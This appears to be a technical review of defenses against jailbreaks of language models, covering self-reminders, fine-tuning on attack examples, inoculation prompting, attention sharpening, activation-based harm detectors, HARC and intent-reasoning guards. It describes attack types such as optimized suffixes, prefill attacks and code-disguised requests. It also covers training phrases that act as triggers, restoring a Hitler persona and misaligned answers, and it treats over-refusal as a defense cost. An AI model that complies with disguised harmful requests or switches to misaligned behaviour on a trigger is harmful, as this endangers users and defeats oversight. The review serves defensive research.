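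*Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, must lose influence as the conversation grows. A 200-token system prompt makes up 20% of a 1,000-token input but only 1% of a 20,000-token one. This is the dilution problem applied to the defense. The argument assumes that a passage's share of the model's attention is proportional to its share of the input, but guardrail models' attention to unsafe passages in long texts fell much less than this assumption predicts.

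Models become less safe in long conversations. In simulated conversations designed to draw out unsafe answers, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to roughly 45% by the eleventh level. The simulated user's messages later became safer, but the model's answers didn't recover. The earlier conversation therefore seems to keep influencing the model, although the paper cautions that accumulated context may not be the only cause.

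The most direct evidence about warnings comes from many-example attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. *PANDAS* (2025) reports that a self-reminder reduced the success rate of one such attack from 18% to 4% when the prompt contained 8 examples, but at 128 examples the attack succeeded 70% of the time with the reminder and 62% without it. The reminder's effect may have faded as the prompt grew longer, or it may have stayed just as strong and been outweighed by the many additional demonstrations of compliance. Researchers would need to test this by keeping the attack the same and adding only harmless text between the reminder and the request.

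The position of an instruction also matters, though perhaps less than its content. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) varied where models received the same instructions about how to carry out a task. The models followed 26% of the instructions when these were in a tool's description and 65% when the prompt repeated them. Content explained four times as much of the variation as position did. Repetition is the counterpart of a booster, and the self-reminder already uses it by appearing before and after the user's message. But the instructions in this study were about procedure, and models may treat safety warnings differently.

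A warning placed late in the prompt, close to where the answer begins, might get more attention but carry less authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how strongly a model's activations mark each token as part of the system prompt. This signal weakened rapidly with distance from the start of the input, and it depended more on position than on the tags that are supposed to identify a system prompt.

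The position of harmful material in the text hardly mattered in the one test that looked for an effect. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the pieces of a harmful request through long texts and found that models were less safe when the texts were longer. The paper suggests that models can often put the pieces together and still fail to refuse, so a warning that only helps a model notice the harm might not be enough.

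Some developers avoid the problem by enforcing the rule outside the prompt. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm whose instructions include an obstacle to avoid. By the time the arm nears the obstacle, that instruction may be tens of thousands of tokens back. The system therefore stores the obstacle's location separately and checks the planned route before the arm moves. This works well for rules that software can check, such as staying out of a marked space, but a check for whether a request is harmful is much harder to write.

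## Does training on examples of attacks protect language models?

Training on labeled examples of attacks can protect models better than a warning in the prompt, at least when the new attacks resemble the examples. This training only partly resembles inoculating people against persuasion, because the examples are usually full-strength attacks rather than weakened ones, and the model may learn a stock refusal instead of how to answer the attack. "Inoculation prompting" shares the name but works in nearly the opposite way, and using its prompt phrase later can bring back the unwanted behavior.

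### Is it inoculation?

McGuire's inoculation combines a threat with a weakened argument and its refutation, and the protection extends to new arguments. Three training methods come close to this. Kanaan and colleagues, who tested warnings about false notices, also fine-tuned two small models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the requested action. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes "model immunization", or fine-tuning on false claims paired with corrections. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained a guardrail model to block variants of jailbreaks it had seen only once.

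| Element | Kanaan and colleagues | Raza and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened attack | No, complete false notices | No, real false claims | No, successful jailbreaks and generated variants |
| Refutation | The same sentence for every notice | A separate correction for each claim | None, only a label |
| Test on new attacks | Real scams and false claims | New claims, including other topics | Unseen variants of the same attacks |

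None of the methods weakens the individual attacks. When Raza and colleagues write of a "dose", they mean the share of false claims in the training data. People may need a weak argument because they have to be able to defeat it, but a model can train on attacks of any strength because the training data includes the right response.

The methods also have no real counterpart to threat, because fine-tuning directly adjusts the model to make the target response more likely. This may not matter much, since greater threat didn't protect people any better.

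The lack of refutation matters more. In the false-notice training, all 249 refusals gave the same warning, that the message showed signs of being false or a scam and the user should verify it. A model can learn to repeat this warning without learning what is wrong with any particular notice. The corrections used in model immunization are closer to McGuire's refutations, and so is OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models on reasoning about why a request breaks a rule.

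### Training on false notices

Kanaan and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on 204 real attacks, taken from scam text messages and fact-checked false claims, and on 203 genuine requests. They also trained control models for the same amount, but only on genuine notices. The table shows how often the models carried out the harmful action, with and without a question about credibility beforehand. The last column shows how many genuine requests the models still completed after training on false notices.

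| Model and test | Harmful actions, untrained | Harmful actions, control | Harmful actions, trained on false notices | Genuine requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 78% | 97% | 27% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92% | 98% | 71% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 87% | 99% | 16% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 94% | 99% | 44% | 99% |

The control training made both models more willing to act on anything, including scams. On Llama with the rating question, the defense therefore looks more effective when compared with the control (a drop of 70 percentage points) than with the untrained model (50 points). The control is the fairer comparison for a developer who has to train the model to use tools anyway, but a developer who could leave the model untrained would gain less from the defense.

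Unlike the forewarning in the prompt, this training seems to have improved the models' judgment as well as their caution. With the rating question, the discrimination score rose from 1.2 to 2.4 on Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 on Gemma. The forewarning had lowered that score in three models, though on a different set of notices.

Protection was much weaker without the rating question. On Llama, protection also varied between training runs, so the true effect relative to the control could range from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. The training conversations contained no rating question, so the models weren't simply responding to a familiar format. The question seems to add protection of its own, as it did for untrained models.

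Asking the trained Gemma model for a rating reduced harmful actions from 44% to 16%, but it also reduced completed genuine requests from 99% to 84%. The model's discrimination score was higher without the question (2.5 against 2.0), which suggests that the question mostly made the model more cautious overall. These scores are rough, because small changes in a rate near 99% change them a lot.

Fine-tuning protected the models better than a prebunk. With the rating question, the prebunk written like a news report reduced harmful actions from 78% to 56% on Llama and from 87% to 85% on Gemma, both without fine-tuning. Adding the same prebunk to the fine-tuned models reduced harmful actions to 13% and 7%, but the models then completed only 76% and 72% of genuine requests. Kanaan and colleagues advise against combining fine-tuning with a prebunk.

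The real attacks came from different sources than the AI-generated training notices, so the models did more than memorize those notices. But 192 of the 249 false notices came from two groups of topics dominated by scams, and the models had the same four tools in training and testing. The experiment doesn't show how well the protection would carry over to unfamiliar tools or less recognizable deception.

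### Training on corrected falsehoods

Raza and colleagues argue that removing false claims from training data isn't enough, because models also learn the ways of speaking that make falsehoods persuasive, such as invented citations and questions with a false premise. They collected 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had found false, and paired each with a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 ordinary question-and-answer pairs, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples.

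Four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters rejected an average of 76% of new false claims, up from 46%. Their average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 40% to 53%, and their scores on a general knowledge test fell by only half a point.

The next table shows how the share of false claims in the training data affected one of the models, Mistral-7B.

| Share of false claims | False claims rejected | TruthfulQA accuracy | General knowledge score |
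|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4 |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2 |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9 |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1 |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%. Going from 10% to 20% added little and cost almost two points of general knowledge.

The 0% row is the original model, not a model trained only on the ordinary pairs, so some of the improvement could come from additional training of any kind. In the false-notice experiment, the control training changed the models' behavior considerably, though for the worse.

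The rejection rate also can't show whether training made a model better at telling true claims from false ones or just more likely to reject both, a weakness it shares with studies that count only how many false headlines people reject. Suppose a model rejects 46% of false claims and 10% of true ones before training, and 76% and 30% afterwards. Its discrimination score would be about 1.2 both times. Raza and colleagues measured rejection only on false claims, and they acknowledge that heavy immunization could cause over-refusal. The TruthfulQA results are some evidence against a general increase in rejection, because a model can't answer questions correctly just by rejecting everything.

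In a separate experiment, they trained a model only on false health claims. It rejected 84% of new health claims, 69% of science claims and 62% of political claims. The rates for science and political claims are well above the original models' average of 46%, though the original rates for those topics may have differed from that average. Prebunks about manipulation techniques are meant to produce this kind of transfer across topics in people, and the result fits the idea that the model learned something about how false claims sound.

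### Blocking variants of a new jailbreak

Peng and colleagues assumed that no defense will stop every jailbreak, so they proposed that developers watch for new ones and respond quickly. To test this approach, they gave five defenses one or a few examples of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar jailbreaks per strategy, which the defenses could also use.

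The best defense was a guardrail model fine-tuned to classify incoming prompts. After a single real example of each attack strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 for variants it had not been trained on, such as requests in a different code. An attack that originally succeeded half the time would now succeed about 0.2% of the time in its familiar form and about 3% of the time as a new variant.

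A simpler defense that searched prompts for known text patterns also did well against familiar attacks but lost much more of its effectiveness against the variants. Generating more examples greatly improved the fine-tuned guardrail, while using a more capable model to generate them helped less. So the single example was enough only because it was used to generate a much larger training set.

The guardrail hardly increased refusals of ordinary user queries. This result makes it look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers set its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady and trained it on queries from the same collection they used for testing. Ordinary queries also look nothing like jailbreaks, so the test is weak evidence of how often the guardrail would refuse harmless requests with unusual framing.

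These results are from 2024, and the training changed only the guardrail. The model that answers was no more resistant than before, much as a spam filter protects people without making them harder to fool.

The unseen variants were still modifications of known attacks. More recent experiments by Gautam and colleagues tested whether training against one kind of failure also reduces another. They used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt wrapped in other text as it does to the prompt alone. On Gemma-3-27B, one version trained only on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view. Another version trained on sycophancy made the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

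In another test, the attack listed biographical facts about a person until the model took on that person's identity. Two of the four versions of the training, using only facts about Hitler, stopped the model from adopting any of 43 other identities, but one of them also made it behave worse in harmless cases. Training can therefore protect a model against attacks it hasn't seen, depending on what exactly the training keeps consistent.

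Defenses generally do worse once attackers adapt to them. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers have publicly broken even strong defenses within hours of release.

### Inoculation prompting

Two research groups independently developed inoculation prompting, a method for training models on data that teaches a useful skill along with a bad habit (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*). They added an instruction asking for the bad habit to the training prompts, then left it out when they used the model.

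For example, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both traits. When the training prompts told it to speak Spanish, it learned to capitalize its answers fairly often but still replied in English.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss on each example, which is

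$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the response. If it gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, so training has a lot to correct. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.1. There is then little pressure on the model to become a Spanish speaker in general. Nothing in the prompt predicts the capital letters, so the model still has to learn those.

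The effect of wording supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues found that instructions worked only if they described the unwanted trait, and a similar-looking instruction that left it out had no effect. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction brought out a bad habit before training, the better it tended to prevent the habit afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the original model didn't follow the instructions at all.

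Inoculation prompting works differently from McGuire's inoculation and from model immunization, which both supply an answer to the attack. It trains the model to produce the bad behavior on request, so that the model doesn't learn to produce it without being asked.

The shared name has already led people to connect the two ideas. In a 2026 comment reported in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, University of Cambridge psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko argue that language models need immunizing against medical falsehoods. They were responding to a study of 20 models that found they were especially likely to accept false medical claims written in authoritative clinical language.

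Van der Linden and Kyrychenko suggest fine-tuning a model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation. They expect the model to understand misinformation better and to push back on false claims once the instruction is removed. This may work, but the original experiments give it only limited support. They mainly show that the instruction reduces the damage from flawed training data, not that deliberately adding false claims makes a model better at resisting falsehoods.

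The method can also make a model easier to misuse. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and the method made two of them more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behavior. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, also complied with harmful requests in general more often, though two other models did so slightly less often.

Another risk is that the training phrase becomes a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all to questions with an unusual formatting instruction. They used inoculation prompting to keep the model from taking on his identity. The table shows how the models responded when tested with that formatting. Misaligned answers are harmful or hostile responses to unrelated questions.

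| Training | System prompt in the test | Model said its name was Hitler | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | None | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculation | None | At most 1% in seven of ten models | 6% |
| Inoculation | The training phrase | Nearly 100% | 13% |

The inoculation worked well until the inoculation phrase appeared again. The models then identified as Hitler far more often than models trained without the phrase. Related phrases could also bring the identity back, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. The effect varied a lot between training runs, and with one related phrase, models claimed to be Hitler anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. A different inoculation phrase was safer, because only very similar wording brought the identity back.

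In an experiment on insecure code, even system prompts that described the assistant as honest or truth-seeking led to misaligned answers, though the same prompts had no such effect on the original model. A safety test with no system prompt would have missed the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues reduced the effect by training a model on its own answers instead of another model's. On a set of deliberately wrong trivia answers, the training phrase produced misaligned responses 12% of the time instead of 22%, and related phrases produced none. Gautam and colleagues applied consistency training after the inoculation. In three models, misaligned answers fell to nearly zero even when the prompt included the original phrase.

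## Do defenses that restore attention to the request work?

Defenses that act on a model's attention stop many jailbreaks, but there is little evidence that they work by restoring attention to the request. Two of them change attention in nearly opposite ways, yet both protect models against optimized suffixes. A signal of harm survives many jailbreaks, and defenses that use this signal have a firmer basis. They have done well in tests, though not against every disguise.

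### Sharpening attention

If a jailbreak works by drawing attention away from the request, giving the attention back should make the model refuse again. Hu and colleagues tried this with attention sharpening, which divides each attention score by a number *T* below 1, called the temperature, before softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 this is ordinary softmax, and lower temperatures increase the largest weights at the expense of the others. Raising every ordinary weight to the power 1/*T* and rescaling gives the same result. Once the model has begun to answer, the method only redistributes attention within the prompt, so the prompt's total share stays the same.

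Suppose the request is one token with a weight of 0.30 and the wrapper has the other 0.70. The table compares a wrapper of seven equal tokens (0.10 each) with one that has a strong token (0.40) and six weak ones (0.05 each).

| Temperature | Request's weight, equal wrapper tokens | Request's weight, one strong wrapper token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.19 |

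Sharpening restores attention to the request with the equal wrapper, but not with the strong token. In that case, a temperature of 0.2 gives the strong token 0.81 of the attention and leaves the request with less than it had before sharpening. Attention sinks could cause the same problem, because many attention heads give their largest weight to the first token of the text.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening may fix attention on the wrapper. The model could then miss the harmful request and give an off-topic answer, which also counts as a failed attack. A lower attack success rate therefore doesn't show that attention returned to the request. Measuring the attention rate under sharpening and counting refusals separately from off-topic answers would show whether it did.

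The researchers compared sharpening with two earlier defenses that alter the input. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's responses. Token Highlighter finds the tokens that contribute most to the jailbreak and shrinks their internal representations. All the jailbreaks in the test had succeeded against the undefended models. The table shows averages over four models. The win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge, comparing answers to ordinary questions, preferred the model's answer to an older model's.

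| Defense | Attack success rate | Win rate | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% | – |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% | None |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% | Two extra passes through the model |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% | 20 times as much in total |

Sharpening takes little compute, but about half the attacks still worked against it. Hu and colleagues consider SmoothLLM impractical because of its low win rate, though their comparison isn't quite fair. They meant to tune all three defenses to the same attack success rate, but SmoothLLM stopped far more attacks than the other two even at the weakest setting they tried. A weaker setting might have preserved more answer quality.

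When SmoothLLM or Token Highlighter was made stronger, suffix attacks succeeded less often and the attention rate rose. This fits the distraction hypothesis, but both defenses also damage the suffix. A damaged suffix would probably attract less attention and work less well even if attention had nothing to do with its success.

Sharpening also reduced attack success when the team optimized new suffixes against the sharpened models. Average success was 42% without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Success fell most on Qwen2.5-7B, from 63% to 11%, while on Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 11% to 9%. However, sharpening pushes many weights close to 0 or 1, where small changes in the scores have little effect. This could hamper the search program without making the model any safer against other kinds of search.

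### Weakening the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues took almost the opposite approach. Their defense looks at what the user's message contributes to the last template tokens, where optimized suffixes have their effect, and cuts the 1% of contributions with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. It doesn't require identifying which part of the message is the suffix.

On 1,500 prompts with optimized suffixes, attack success fell from about 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores fell by at most 2.2 points on a test of ordinary answers and 1 point on a test of general knowledge.

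Sharpening strengthens the largest attention weights and the second defense weakens them, so they can't both be correcting the same fault in the same heads. The second defense also acts after softmax, so the weight it removes doesn't go to any other token. This increases the request's share of the head's output without increasing the attention weight on the request. The result therefore fits the idea that a suffix works through what it adds to the activations at least as well as it fits the idea that a suffix works by taking attention from the request.

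Ben-Tov and colleagues tested only suffixes that a search program had optimized against undefended models. An attacker who knew about the defense could look for suffixes that spread their influence over many small contributions.

### Training a model to attend alike

Attention consistency training makes attention itself the target. Gautam and colleagues ran each request through the original model without a wrapper and through the model in training with one. They then trained the second model to match the first model's attention at the tokens that both prompts share. They measured the mismatch between two sets of weights, *p* and *q*, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

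$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if the weights are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap at all. If a head divides its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens without the wrapper and 0.4 to 0.6 with it, the divergence is 0.09. Training reduces the average divergence over all heads, layers and shared tokens.

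The table shows attack success rates before and after training on three collections of harmful requests.

| Model | ClearHarm | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51% → 23% | 42% → 11% | 32% → 21% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49% → 24% | 34% → 14% | 29% → 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 31% | 19% → 17% | 31% → 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% → 30% | 20% → 18% | 17% → 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6% → 27% | 2% → 22% | 5% → 25% |
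| Average | 35% → 27% | 23% → 16% | 23% → 25% |

The results behind the averages varied widely between models. Both Gemma models became much safer on two of the collections, Llama hardly changed, and Qwen3-4B became far easier to attack. On ClearHarm, the five models started between 6% and 51% and ended between 23% and 31%, so the training seems to have moved them toward a similar level of safety rather than making each one safer. On WildJailbreak, the training didn't help on average, even though its prompts came from that collection.

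Qwen3-4B initially refused so reliably that it supplied only 65 usable training prompts, compared with 137 to 175 for the other models. But this shortage probably isn't the whole explanation, because two other versions of consistency training, which matched the model's answers or its activations outside the attention heads, left Qwen3-4B's ClearHarm rate at 8% and 11%.

The same method worked much better and more reliably against sycophancy than against jailbreaks. On unfamiliar questions, it reduced the influence of a user's suggested wrong answer to about 2% of its original size. More consistent attention may not be the only cause, because the training shifted the model's activations in much the same direction as methods that never targeted attention.

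The method has almost nothing to correct in prefill attacks, since they don't change the attention within the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, these attacks raised compliance by 52 percentage points before training with this method and 46 points after it. On Gemma-3-27B, the increase stayed at 36 points. Training the models to give consistent answers eliminated the increase in both.

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) changes how much selected attention heads contribute instead of where they attend. This defense multiplies the outputs of 20% of a model's heads by numbers that depend on the prompt, with values above 1 strengthening a head and values below 1 weakening it. Training determines the heads and the multipliers together, and the rest of the model stays the same.

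With only 30 training prompts, half of them harmful, this raised OpenChat-3.5's rejection rate for harmful prompts from 43% to 92% and Llama-3.1's from 87% to nearly 100%. The test covered nine kinds of attack, six of them absent from training. Over-refusal rose from 7.6% to 13.2% on Llama but hardly changed on OpenChat. These results agree with the earlier evidence that a small number of heads can control refusal, but they could have occurred without the heads attending to the request more than before.

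### Reading the surviving signal of harm

Some defenses check the model's activations for signs that it has recognized harm, rather than relying on it to refuse. Yin and colleagues built such a detector without training a new model. They found places in the network where activations for harmful and harmless inputs overlap little, then combined the strongest signals there into a score. The detector classifies an input as harmful if its score is above a set threshold.

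They measured accuracy with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying harmful and harmless inputs. Half the inputs in their data were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would score only 0.33. The table shows averages over ten collections, some of which contain jailbreaks.

| Model | Model's own refusals | Detector reading its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
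| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |

On Llama-3-8B, the detector did slightly better than WildGuard, a model trained to recognize unsafe text (0.880). The largest gains were on jailbreaks. For example, Qwen-7B's refusals scored 0.483 on WildJailbreak, while the detector scored 0.907. The activations contain information that the models don't use when deciding whether to refuse.

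The detector still depends on the model. On one collection of jailbreaks, it did worse than Llama-2's own refusals (0.797 against 0.832). Harmful requests are also much rarer in ordinary traffic than in these tests, so false alarms would matter more. Developers can read their own models' activations, but customers who use a model through an online service usually can't.

### Connecting harmfulness to refusal

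Chua and colleagues designed HARC to make the model act on the harm it recognizes. HARC fine-tunes a model so that the harmfulness and refusal signals appear together. For a harmful request, the main part of the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, m-h) + \max(0,\, m-r)$$

where *h* and *r* are the strengths of the harmfulness and refusal signals and *m* is the strength they should reach. If *m* is 0.5 and a request produces a harmfulness signal of 0.6 but a refusal signal of −0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.6. Training then has to strengthen only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, it pushes both signals down to zero or below.

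Chua and colleagues apply the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because some models recognize the harm only once they start answering. Other parts of the loss train the model to refuse in words and to keep its ordinary answers close to the original ones. The next table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The first four rows are attack success rates, and the last is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

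| Test | Llama, original | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, HARC | Qwen, original | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded requests | 47% | 5% | 6% | 75% | 16% | 14% |
| Persuasion | 66% | 4% | 1% | 73% | 28% | 4% |
| Nested fiction | 25% | 9% | 1% | 64% | 9% | 1% |
| Requests disguised as code | 35% | 46% | 29% | 42% | 51% | 34% |
| Over-refusal | 11% | 24% | 4% | 9% | 34% | 3% |

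Ordinary fine-tuning made the models refuse more requests of every kind except those disguised as code. HARC reduced the success of most attacks at least as much and also reduced over-refusal, so it made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful training examples were plain requests, so the protection carried over to wrappers the models had not trained on.

The exception was code attacks, whose success HARC reduced by less than a fifth. In the original models, these attacks suppress both signals in the prompt, so HARC has little to strengthen. But that may not be the only reason, since direct preference optimization alone cut the success rate of code attacks on Llama to 16%. Combining the two methods reduced average attack success on Llama to 1.5%, but on Qwen the combination did worse than HARC alone (26% compared with 13%).

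HARC also worked on Llama-3.1-70B, where the success rate of code attacks fell from 69% to 24% and that of the other three kinds fell to below 1%. Chua and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to defeat HARC, but they found that someone with access to the model's weights could undo the protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

### Stating the request without its wrapper

A more literal way to remove a distraction is to take away the wrapper before judging the request. In *SAID* (2025), the model first summarizes the user's core aims, then tests each aim combined with a short safety phrase. If it refuses any of them, it refuses the whole request. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) instead fine-tunes the model to state the intent behind an instruction before answering it. GPT-4.1 writes the training examples and, for jailbreaks, receives the original harmful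 request as a guide.

*IntentionReasoner* (2025) gives this job to a separate guard model. The table shows average success rates for five kinds of attack.

| Guard | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| LlamaGuard3 (8B) | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Intent-reasoning guard (3B) | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Intent-reasoning guard (7B) | 0% | 0.8% |

Ordinary guards already stopped most attacks, so reasoning about intent could add only a few percentage points. Most of the difference came from one attack that rewrites the request and places it inside another task. WildGuard let 20% of these attacks through on Llama and 26% on DeepSeek, compared with 0% and 4% for the larger intent-reasoning guard. Reasoning about intent seems most useful when the request is well hidden.

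SENTINEL, a defense described in *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), extracts the intent without asking any model to describe it. It relies on the assumption that a harmful answer will resemble what the attacker wants, however long the wrapper is. As the model writes, SENTINEL compares short stretches of the answer with short stretches of the prompt and keeps only the parts that match. It then measures those parts along the refusal direction and stops the answer if the score is too high.

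Chen, Wang and colleagues report attack success below 5% on Mistral-7B and about 3% on Llama-3-8B. They set the threshold so that about 97.5% of harmless prompts should pass. At that rate, the defense would refuse a much smaller share of harmless requests than intention analysis did on Llama in the earlier comparison of prompts, although the two tests used different harmless requests.

Removing the wrapper, like attention knockout, takes away its content as well as its competition for attention. These defenses can therefore work against jailbreaks that don't rely on distraction. This is useful to developers, but it means that a defense's success doesn't show that the jailbreak worked by distraction.

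### Matching the defense to the failure

The causal evidence favors different defenses for different jailbreaks. Optimized suffixes depend on their influence over the last template tokens, so a defense that weakens that influence makes sense. With persona wrappers and prefill attacks, the model often detects the harm but doesn't refuse, and HARC addresses this failure by connecting detection to refusal. Requests disguised as code need a defense that can uncover the intent, because the model may have little internal signal of harm to read or strengthen until it starts to answer.

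For a developer who has to choose one approach, using the harm signal looks more promising than restoring attention because it doesn't require knowing how the wrapper suppressed the refusal. But the test results don't show which works better. The tests used different attacks and mostly different rival defenses, and a 51% success rate on jailbreaks selected because they had worked isn't comparable with a 9% average on a general set.

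A better test of restored attention would include harmless requests in distracting wrappers. If distraction is the problem, restoring attention to the request should make the model refuse more harmful requests and answer more harmless ones correctly. The win rates for attention sharpening don't test this, because they come from ordinary questions without wrappers.

Research on people has only loose counterparts to these defenses. Psychologists can remove a distraction, but nobody can adjust how a listener divides attention between the words of a speech. HARC is closest in purpose to an accuracy prompt, which encourages people to make a judgment they are already capable of. But an accuracy prompt has to do this at the moment of decision, while HARC changes the model permanently.

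Restating a request clearly can also make people more likely to comply. Customers were more likely to buy when sellers restated a confusing price clearly, but they had little reason to refuse the offer. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has a strong tendency to refuse once the request is clear, so restating it should help the defender.
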